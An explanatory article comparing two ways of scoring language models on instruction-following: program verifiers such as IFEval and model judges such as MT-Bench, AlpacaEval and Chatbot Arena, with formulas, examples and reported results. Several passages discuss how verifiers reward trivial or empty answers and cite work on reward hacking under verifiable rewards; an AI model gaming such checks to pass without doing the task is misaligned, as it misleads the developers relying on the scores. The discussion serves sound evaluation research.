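# Program-checked constraints and model-judged preference as measures of instruction-following

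## What is being measured, and the two ways of scoring it

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Instruction-following is its ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks. Developers measure this ability with benchmarks so that they can tell whether a new model is better than the old one. A benchmark is a set of prompts plus a rule for scoring the answers, and most use one of two rules. Under the first, a short program checks each answer for features that the prompt demanded, such as a word limit. Under the second, another language model grades each answer, or reads two answers and picks the better one. Both kinds are called instruction-following benchmarks, but they measure rather different things.

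### Requests and constraints

Most prompts contain both a request and constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines the request as the task the user wants done and the constraints as the conditions the answer must meet. For example, "Write a recipe for lentil soup" is a request, and "Use no more than six ingredients" is a constraint. Meeting the constraint is useful only if the answer is also a recipe for lentil soup.

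Users leave many constraints unstated. Someone who asks in English for a soup recipe expects a reply in English, an edible soup, and no essay on the dish's history before the recipe. These implied constraints matter as much as the stated ones, but the request contains no wording to check them against. It is also sometimes unclear whether a phrase is a constraint or part of the request itself. For example, "for a five-year-old" could be a condition on an explanation or part of what the user wants explained.

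Researchers disagree on what counts as success. Yoon and colleagues say a model follows an instruction only if it meets the constraints and also gives a substantive answer to the request. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper about training methods, splits an instruction into a task description $x$ and a set of constraints $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$, and counts the instruction as followed if the output meets every constraint in $C$. Read literally, this definition does not require the output to address $x$. Adding "answers the question" to $C$ would supply that requirement, but no short program can check it.

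*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, contrasts countable demands that a program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words", with demands such as "write with a funny tone", where nobody has fixed what counts as funny. A countable demand is called a verifiable constraint, and the program that returns pass or fail for it is a verifier. Some newer work uses both verifiers and model grading. *LIFT* (2026), which attaches constraints to particular parts of a document, uses code to check whether the text is in Spanish or uses the word "cards" three to six times, and a model to grade the less countable demands from 1 to 5.

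### One prompt, scored both ways

The following example, including the answers and the judge's remarks, is invented. The prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in at most 50 words, without commas." The request is for an explanation, and the word limit and the ban on commas are constraints. Zhou and colleagues include both types of constraint in IFEval.

One model gives a short explanation:

Sunlight contains every colour. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more strongly than long ones. Blue light therefore bounces around the atmosphere and reaches the eye from every direction, while red light mostly passes straight through.

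Another gives a fuller one:

The sky looks blue because of Rayleigh scattering. Sunlight looks white but is a mixture of all the colours of the rainbow, each with its own wavelength. The nitrogen and oxygen molecules in the atmosphere are far smaller than the wavelength of visible light, and particles that small scatter short wavelengths much more strongly than long ones. Blue light therefore scatters in every direction, while red and orange travel almost straight on. Violet scatters even more, but the sun emits less of it and our eyes are less sensitive to it. At sunset, the light crosses far more air and loses most of its blue, so it looks red.

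A third model replies with one word:

> Scattering.

The verifiers for this prompt need one line of code each:

```
len(answer.split()) <= 50
"," not in answer
```

A model judge gets the prompt, the answer and grading instructions, and writes a verdict.

| Answer | At most 50 words | No commas | What a judge might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation (36 words) | pass | pass | "Correct and clear, if a little brief. 8 out of 10." |
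| Long explanation (120 words, ten commas) | fail | fail | "Accurate, thorough and well written. 9 out of 10." Or: "Good physics, but it ignores both limits. 4 out of 10." |
| One word | pass | pass | "Names the phenomenon and explains nothing. 2 out of 10." |

The verifiers give the short explanation and the one-word reply the same top score. They would give "Banana." that score too, because neither line of code uses the question. This also makes them convenient, since the same two lines work for any request, take almost no compute, and return the same result every time. The judge can easily detect that one word is not an explanation. Its score for the long answer is much less certain, because it depends on how heavily the judge weighs the two limits against the quality of the physics, and a different model or a differently worded grading prompt could change the result.

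A person would presumably rank the short explanation first, but people might well disagree about which answer comes second. The long answer is useless if the text has to fit on a museum label, but far better than "Scattering." if "at most 50 words" was only a rough request for brevity.

### From human votes to model judges

The model judge substitutes for human judges, and the best-known way to collect human judgments directly is Chatbot Arena. Academic researchers opened this website in 2023, and the project has since become a company (LMArena, *Arena-Rank*). A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until a winner emerges (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not affect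 the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades because it is hard to get so many strangers to grade on the same scale. But a vote doesn't record the voter's reasons. A visitor who preferred the long explanation of the sky might have liked its accuracy or its polish, or might have forgotten the word limit.

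To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical tool for paired comparisons. It gives each language model $i$ a single strength $\xi_i$ and supposes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_j - \xi_i}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins three votes in four against model B, and B wins three in four against model C. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, and this method multiplies them, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or nine votes in ten, even if no one has compared the two directly. A site can therefore rank dozens of models without collecting many votes for every pair.

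Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which updates the ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits players who improve, but a language model mostly stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site therefore switched to fitting all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The published numbers still look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1000, a step it calls purely cosmetic. In the site's early Elo code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a model that wins three votes in four is about 191 points ahead.

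Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and it reweights votes so that the pairs it shows most often do not distort the ratings, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) added "style control", a version of the ranking that adjusts for an answer's length, headers, bold type and lists. Each model still gets only one number per ranking, so a model that writes good poems but ignores word limits gets a score averaged over whatever visitors typed.

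Human votes are also slow and expensive to collect. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval therefore ask a model, instead of a human voter, which answer is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the judge as a surrogate for humans and has it either compare two answers or grade a single one. AlpacaEval has its judge compare each answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the new model's answer.

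A judge's score is a prediction of what people would prefer, and it can mislead in two ways. The judge may predict those preferences wrongly, or people may have been rewarding something other than instruction-following, in which case even a perfect prediction would mislead.

Since 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena has offered provisional scores for new models based on automatic votes. These votes come from a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past human votes to assign higher numbers to the answers people tend to choose. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

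### How models learn to follow instructions

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. With only this training, it might well respond to a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which commonly has several stages.

The model is first trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from prompts paired with good answers to produce similar ones. The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers where a person or a model has marked one as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model on the preferences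 and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The last stage that matters here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers to a prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more probable. Developers use this for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and it works for verifiable constraints too. Yoon and colleagues define the verifier reward as the share of a prompt's constraints that the answer meets. If a prompt has $n$ constraints, and $v_i$ is 1 when the answer passes the verifier for constraint number $i$ and 0 when it fails, the reward is

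$$R = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

In the sky example, the short explanation and "Scattering." each score 1, and the long explanation scores 0. A good 40-word explanation with one comma scores 0.5, half as much as the one-word reply.

Each way of scoring therefore has a counterpart in training. Preference optimisation pushes a model towards the kind of answer that judges and voters choose, while RLVR on constraints pushes it towards passing verifiers. This makes a high score harder to interpret, because the model may have been trained for that kind of test. The developers of OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, published versions from after the DPO stage and from after the RLVR stage, so outside researchers can run both kinds of benchmark on each and compare the results.

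### Comparing two rankings

If the two kinds of benchmark measured the same ability, they ought to put models in roughly the same order. The usual way to check is a rank correlation, here Spearman's coefficient. Rank $n$ models by each score, take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and compute (when there are no ties)

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank first to fifth on constraint satisfaction, the share of constraints (or of whole prompts) that pass the verifiers. On win rate, they rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth. Four models differ by one place, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Because $\rho$ depends only on order, a tiny lead counts the same as a huge one. With only a handful of models,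 one swap can change $\rho$ considerably.

### The positions and the disputes

There are broadly three views on how to score instruction-following. The first is that a benchmark should test only what a program can check, as IFEval does, and accept a narrow scope so that anyone can reproduce the results. Supporters of MT-Bench and AlpacaEval answer that users care about the whole response, and that a strong model is the most practical substitute for a user. The third view keeps the model judge but gives it a rubric, a list of separate requirements to mark as met or not met. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing such judges, describes recent work as moving in this direction. Much of the disagreement depends on five questions that experiments can address. Do model judges reward length for its own sake? Do they prefer an attractive answer to one that complies? Does a high constraint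 score carry over to constraints the model has not trained on? Do the two kinds of score rank models similarly? Does meeting the constraint make the answer worse?

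## The case for checking constraints by program

The argument for verifiers starts from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and they are hard to reproduce because different raters may give different scores. A model judge is faster, but its scores are only as good as the judging model. Zhou and colleagues make both points in their case for IFEval and add that nobody can guarantee a judge's verdicts are correct.

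A verifier like the one in the sky example is cheap and consistent, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the code. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of the same kind in Brazilian Portuguese. Generating answers to 500 prompts cost between 13 cents and about 11 dollars per model, and checking them required no further model calls.

Some constraints also matter because another program will read the answer. Suppose a shop's website requests product details from a model in JSON, a format for structured data. One friendly sentence before the data can break the page. A model judge might overlook that sentence or even score the answer higher for it, whereas a verifier that tries to parse the answer tests whether the website can read it.

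### What IFEval contains

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Answer entirely in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Write at least, around or at most a given number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly four bullet points |
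| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Change cases | 3 | Write only in lower case |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose types of constraint that they considered either easy to check or common in real use. Some are easy to check but uncommon, since few people need an answer without commas. Most types have a setting, such as the number of words or the keyword, so one type can produce many constraints.

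The simplest way to build prompts would be to add several constraints to the end of a request such as "write an essay", but the constraints could clash. For example, an answer can't easily have five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. The prompts would also sound alike, and a model might do well only because it recognised one particular wording.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built the prompts in four steps. They first added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each request. They then used few-shot prompting, which means giving a language model a few worked examples of a task before the task itself, to find and remove prompts that made no sense. They used few-shot prompting again to reword the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts one by one. The finished set has 541 prompts.

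### From verdicts to scores

A program that looks for an exact string can fail an answer that a person would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake". A model might bold the sentence in Markdown, a simple system for formatting text, by typing two asterisks on each side of it. The added asterisks would stop the string from matching even though the words are right.

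IFEval therefore reports two versions of each score. Strict accuracy uses the raw answer. Loose accuracy also uses edited copies of it, which a program makes with three transformations: removing Markdown's asterisks, removing the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and removing the last line (often "Hope it helps."). The program can apply or skip each transformation, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions, including the unedited answer. The answer passes if any version passes. If $v_c(r)$ is the verifier's result, 1 or 0, for constraint $c$ on answer $r$, and $T_1, \dots, T_8$ are the eight ways of editing an answer, then

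$$\text{loose}_c(r) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v_c(T_t(r))$$

There are also two ways to add up the verdicts. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model met (Zhou and colleagues call constraints "instructions"). Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met every constraint. Suppose one prompt asks for a poem in lower case without commas, and another asks for a letter of at most 100 words with a postscript. A model meets both constraints on the poem and adds the postscript, but its letter is too long. Its instruction-level accuracy is 75%, because it met three of the four constraints, and its prompt-level accuracy is 50%, because it met every constraint in one of the two prompts.

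Combining two ways of checking with two ways of counting gives four scores. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported all four for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small model from Google.

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| By prompt, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| By instruction, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| By instruction, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

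They warn against comparing the two models directly, because the models differ greatly in size. The table still shows how much the choice of score matters, since GPT-4's highest score is more than eight points above its lowest on the same answers.

Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as a prompt gains constraints. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it meets all three $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ of the time. For 90% prompt-level accuracy, it would have to meet each constraint 96.5% of the time. Real constraints are not independent, because some requests are hard in every respect and some constraints interfere with each other, but *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same broad pattern: as the number of constraints in its ManyIFEval benchmark rose, prompt-level accuracy fell steadily while instruction-level accuracy changed relatively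 little, though both measures ranked the models in the same order. A prompt-level score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many constraints each prompt has.

### Scores since 2023

By May 2026 many models had little room left to improve on IFEval. *OpenCompass* (2026), a paper by the Shanghai AI Laboratory team behind the testing platform of that name, lists IFEval scores for 52 models, 20 of them above 90%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 94.64%, Kimi-K2.5 93.90%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 92.79%. The team doesn't specify which of the four accuracies it reports, but the scores all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 541 (94.64% is 512 prompts), so they are presumably prompt-level.

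Small gaps between such scores may be due to chance. The 541 prompts are a sample of the many that Zhou and colleagues could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different results. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 3.6 points either way at GPT-4's score of 76.89%, and about 1.9 points at a score of 94.64%. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 1.85 points, or ten prompts.

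Both models answered the same prompts, so a better test would look only at the prompts where one passed and the other failed. If GPT-5 won 15 of those and lost 5, its lead would be fairly convincing. If it won 40 and lost 30, the lead would still be ten prompts but could easily be luck. A leaderboard of overall scores doesn't include these counts.

When scores are high, IFEval also stops distinguishing between models that differ in other ways. In the same table, JT-Think ties with GPT-5 on IFEval but gets 66% on a set of competition mathematics problems where GPT-5 gets 94%. IFEval can therefore no longer help much in choosing between the leading models, though this isn't necessarily a fault, because obeying a word limit is a different skill from mathematics.

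A harder version of IFEval leaves models more room for improvement. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, had a language model write nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three variants reword the prompt, three add another constraint that doesn't affect the original ones, and three change a setting or the request. A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on this test.

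Part of that drop comes from requiring ten passes instead of one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance on each of ten independent prompts, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is below its actual score of 78.4%. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, passed 92.1% of the original prompts. It scored 85.6% when it had to pass the same prompt ten times and 71.0% when it had to pass all ten variants, so changing the prompt evidently lowered its score more than the randomness in its answers did. However, some variants are harder than the original. One changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The variants also mostly stay with IFEval's own 25 types of constraint. Another benchmark, IFBench, tests whether models do as well on new types.

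The two figures for GPT-5 on the ordinary test, 94.64% and 95.9%, also show a limit to reproducibility. A verifier always scores the same answer the same way, but two labs using different settings can get different answers from the same model. Dong and colleagues had also corrected some of the prompts.

### When the verifier is wrong

Loose checking removes some mistaken failures but adds mistaken passes. Suppose a prompt allows 50 words and the answer has 55. If the first line has at least five words, the answer passes once that line is removed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use loose accuracy to supplement strict accuracy. In their results, loose checking passed 13 more of GPT-4's answers and 21 more of PaLM 2 S's. Some of those answers did follow the instructions, like the one with the bold postscript, and others probably did not.

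Other errors come from the prompts and the settings. Dong and colleagues list five IFEval prompts that contradict their own verifiers. One asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the verifier passes only answers that use it fewer than six times. Another six prompts tell the model to repeat a request that contains commas without using any commas. Under strict checking, a model that followed the first five prompts exactly would fail them, and no answer could pass the other six. These 11 prompts account for two percentage points of the score, slightly more than GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the OpenCompass table. One prompt asks for the character "#" at least four times, but the original code could count only the letters a to z.

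Loose checking can even pass answers to the impossible prompts, because it tests each constraint separately. The full answer passes the test for repeating the request. If the repeated request fills the first line and the rest has no commas, the copy without that line passes the comma test. The program would count both constraints as met, although no single version of the answer meets both.

Bonás and colleagues measured how often their verifiers were wrong. They took 100 verdicts on answers from six models and had a person judge the same constraints without seeing the program's result. The person agreed with the program 92 times. In the other eight cases, the program had failed an answer that the person accepted. Five of these concerned bullet lists, where the program required a minimum number of items that the prompt never mentioned. Two came from the word "nos", which in Portuguese can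 be a pronoun or a contraction meaning "in the". The last came from a list of connecting words that was too short.

None of the 53 passes in the sample was wrong, and Bonás and colleagues conclude that their published scores are lower bounds. They estimate that fixing the errors would raise most models' scores by one or two points. The sample is too small to fully support the claim that the scores are lower bounds, since zero errors in 53 passes is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. But it does suggest that strict verifiers are more likely to be too harsh than too generous.

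It isn't always clear whether a verdict is an error. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 often started its answers with a Markdown heading, which is a line beginning with "#". When Bonás and colleagues asked it to begin one answer with the word "Observando", it wrote a heading whose first word was "Observando". The verifier failed this answer because it began with "#". A reader would see the right word first on a website that displays Markdown, but would see the "#" first in a plain text file. Haiku did the same kind of thing on 13 prompts. The verifier treats these answers consistently, but somebody had to decide whether they count when writing the code.

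### What happens with twenty constraints

IFEval's prompts contain only a few constraints each, while the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot may contain many more. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested what happens as constraints accumulate. They wrote 24 constraints, such as "output valid JSON", "at most 50 words" and "avoid the word 'however'", and set aside two that only a model judge could check. They drew random combinations of up to 20 from the remaining 22. At each size they used 30 combinations with 10 requests for advice, so each figure below is the average share of constraints that a model met across about 300 answers.

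| Constraints in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

The three models perform almost identically with one constraint and very differently with twenty. This is a good argument for harder prompts, because a test with one constraint would not have distinguished them. The ranking also depends on the type of request. On programming problems with twenty constraints, GPT-5-mini nearly tied with Sonnet at about 44%, and Gemini came last.

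Anand and Chattaraj also audited their verifiers. A pilot study had already led them to relax several rules about presentation, such as the capitalisation of headings, which changed 8% of the verdicts. They then compared 19 verifiers' verdicts with about 500 human labels. Eighteen verifiers agreed with the labels every time. The other, which checks for at least two named sources, agreed with 12 of 15 labels and was too strict on the other three. During the audit, they also found a bug in the verifier for short titles, which had counted the opening line of a code block as a title. They fixed it and rescored the saved answers without calling any model again.

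The audit was fairly thin. Each verifier had between 15 and 31 labels, and a verifier that makes no mistakes on 15 labels could still be wrong up to 18% of the time. Three more verifiers had only a spot check. Even so, errors of this size couldn't explain a fall from 96% to 20%.

The larger difficulty is that some combinations of constraints are impossible. Anand and Chattaraj drew constraints at random without removing contradictions, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. Of the 231 possible pairs, they identified 15 that no answer can satisfy. An answer can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150, and valid JSON is incompatible with nine of the other constraints, most of which require Markdown headings, lists or special lines. Their list of pairs implies that an answer to a prompt with twenty constraints can meet at most 16 to 18 of them (80% to 90%), depending on which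 two of the 22 constraints the prompt leaves out.

All three models scored well below that ceiling, so impossible pairs explain only part of the decline. But these pairs also make the score hard to interpret. A model that produces JSON when required may have to break nine other constraints, while one that ignores the JSON requirement breaks only that one and scores much higher. In one example with eight constraints, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and failed four other constraints as a result. A user who needed JSON would have preferred that answer to one that met more constraints but wasn't JSON.

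Other experiments use constraints that don't contradict one another. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in one answer, and accuracy still fell as the number of keywords rose. The strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models also follow instructions less well when the input or the answer is long, and that the order of the instructions matters.

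### How little a pass can mean

An example from Zhou and colleagues' paper illustrates the main objection to verifiers. The prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to include the name, location and year and to use fewer than 487 words. The answer is a single line giving John Gamgee, London and 1876. It passes because the verifier counts the words, and there are about a dozen.

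The verifier doesn't check any of the three facts. It would also have passed an answer that named Napoleon, Paris and 1950, or one that left out the year, which the prompt required. Almost any normal answer would meet the word limit. Yet the model gets the same credit for this prompt as for one that requires careful planning, such as a story that avoids several common words.

The defence of checking constraints by program is that a pass was only meant to show that the answer met the constraint. A failure is more informative. If an answer is too long for the space available, or a program can't read it, good writing won't make it usable, and a verifier can detect such failures consistently and with little computation. A pass removes one reason to reject the answer, but doesn't show whether the answer is true or useful, or whether it addresses the request at all. GPT-5's 94.64% therefore measures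 how often it met constraints of these 25 types, not the share of users who would have got what they asked for.

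## The case for asking a model which answer is better

No short program can check whether an explanation helped the person who asked for it, or whether a speech suits a wedding. Most questions in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are open-ended in this way, and Zheng and colleagues considered it extremely hard to write rules to score the answers. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an answer's wording with a reference text, which is little help when two good answers may share almost no phrases.

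In one of their examples, a user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant, numbers its examples one to three, but all three amount to "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, which the team had trained on conversations, writes about interest rates, inflation and jobs. A verifier that counted numbered items would pass both answers. GPT-4, as the judge, called LLaMA's answer repetitive and chose Vicuna's, as almost any reader would.

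GPT-4 picked the better answer, Vicuna's, but also wrongly called it accurate. The answer claims that the bank's bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when buying bonds normally pushes interest rates down.

Model judges can be useful even if they make mistakes, because human raters make mistakes too. A developer wants to know which answer people would prefer. If a strong model agrees with a person about as often as a second person would, replacing human raters with the model loses little accuracy and saves a lot of time and money. According to the developers' description of *AlpacaEval* on PyPI, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours of work with crowd workers, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with GPT-4. The model can also write out reasons for its choice, which a vote on Chatbot Arena doesn't include.

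### How MT-Bench works

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. In one question, the first turn is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second is "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." In another, the model has to explain economic indicators and then explain them again "like I'm five".

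The model under test answers both turns, and GPT-4 then judges the conversation in one of two ways. In single-answer grading, GPT-4 writes a short explanation and grades one model's answer from 1 to 10. The model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 grades, one for each turn of each question. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4 compares two models' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.

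Pairwise comparison detects small differences better than grading each answer separately, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 4,950 for 100. Single grades avoid this problem, although Zheng and colleagues expect them to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge changes.

The judge needs to see the whole conversation in one prompt. When GPT-4 saw the two turns in separate prompts, it sometimes lost track of what the second turn referred to. In one case, a user asked for a detailed plan for "your second example". Model A's second example was a Dalí painting and model B's was the Mona Lisa. Each model wrote a plan for its own example, but GPT-4 marked A down for not writing about the Mona Lisa.

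Judging mathematics answers required another change. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when asked directly to solve a simple problem about the price of some books. But when it judged two answers to the same problem, one of which was $295, it listed the three correct subtotals and then added them up to $295. In a test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as a reference for grading, reduced this to 3.

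MT-Bench measures something that tests of knowledge miss. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and a small version of Vicuna trained on about 3,000 conversations scored only 37.3. But on MT-Bench, the small Vicuna scored 5.95 out of 10 and LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. The conversations evidently taught the small Vicuna how to answer people.

### What "over 80% agreement" counts

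To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts. Each compared pairs of answers to at least 20 MT-Bench questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. The team also took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. They define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one expert, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

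| Who is compared | Only where both chose a winner | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first turn | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts, first turn | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, second turn | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts, second turn | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 87% | 64% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the middle column, which leaves out every comparison where either GPT-4 or the person declared a tie. It also leaves out pairs where GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers, because the team showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

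Suppose an expert and GPT-4 judge the same ten pairs of answers. Both choose a winner on six pairs, and they choose the same one on five of those. On the other four pairs, at least one of them declares a tie, and both do on only one. Agreement is 5 out of 6, or 83%, if pairs with a tie are excluded, and 6 out of 10, or 60%, if they are included.

The real figures follow much the same pattern. In 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert, both picked a winner. The percentages imply that they agreed on only about a third of the other 484.

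Leaving out ties is a reasonable way to measure how often two judges agree when both have a preference, and the human figures follow the same rule. But it makes unreliable judges look better. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, GPT-3.5 fell to 54% and GPT-4 to 64%. GPT-3.5's verdicts depended on the order of the answers more often, and the middle column drops all of those cases.

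The table also seems to show that GPT-4 agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is counted. If three experts vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three experts. Zheng and colleagues point this out and calculate the ceiling as the agreement reached by always giving the majority's verdict. This would match an individual expert 90% of the time on the first turn without ties, and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% is fairly close to the first ceiling, and its 66% is well below the second.

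Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, again excluding ties. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easy. For a developer choosing between two versions of the same model, agreement is probably closer to 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

When an expert disagreed with GPT-4's judgment, the team showed them its explanation. The experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the experts had missed, or a confident explanation may be persuasive when two answers are about equally good.

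### How AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions from several existing datasets. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) describes the selection as representative of what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open model. The current version, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

For each instruction $x$, the judge compares the new model's answer $z_m$ with the baseline's answer $z_b$, in random order. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so AlpacaEval can read off how strongly the judge leaned towards each answer. If $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ is the probability of preferring the new model's answer and $N = 805$, then

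$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

Suppose there are only four instructions and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. Their average is 0.55, so the win rate is 55%. The original AlpacaEval counted only which answer the judge chose, so this model would have won three times out of four, or 75%. Using probabilities gives narrow wins less weight.

A model identical to the baseline gets a win rate of 50%, and swapping the two turns a win rate of 55% into 45%. The leaderboard now defaults to a length-controlled win rate, which keeps both properties.

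AlpacaEval's developers also compared their judge with people. Four crowd workers voted on each of about 650 pairs of answers. The developers measured how often one worker's vote matched the majority of the other three, and scored the judges the same way. A single worker matched 65.7% of the time, and the first version's GPT-4 judge matched 69.2% of the time. This supports the claim that GPT-4 is as good as one more rater, though always choosing the longer answer would have scored 62.2%.

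GPT-4 and the crowd workers fell short for different reasons. The workers often disagreed with each other, which hiring more of them would average out. GPT-4 was more consistent, but its most common verdict from four attempts still differed from the most common human verdict 28.4% of the time, and running it more often wouldn't remove that gap.

The human votes are also an imperfect standard. They came from 16 people who, according to the PyPI page, tended to favour style over factual accuracy. The developers recommend AlpacaEval for quick checks while building a model but advise against using it to decide whether to release one.

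### How Arena-Hard works

By 2024, MT-Bench scores often failed to distinguish good models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval and 87.4% for their own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto.

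They built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. After removing duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts in other languages than English, they sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

- it asks for something specific
- it needs specialist knowledge
- it has several parts
- it requires problem-solving
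- it calls for creativity
- it demands technical accuracy
- it relates to the real world

The team discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five. They then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" did not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting set leans towards technical work.

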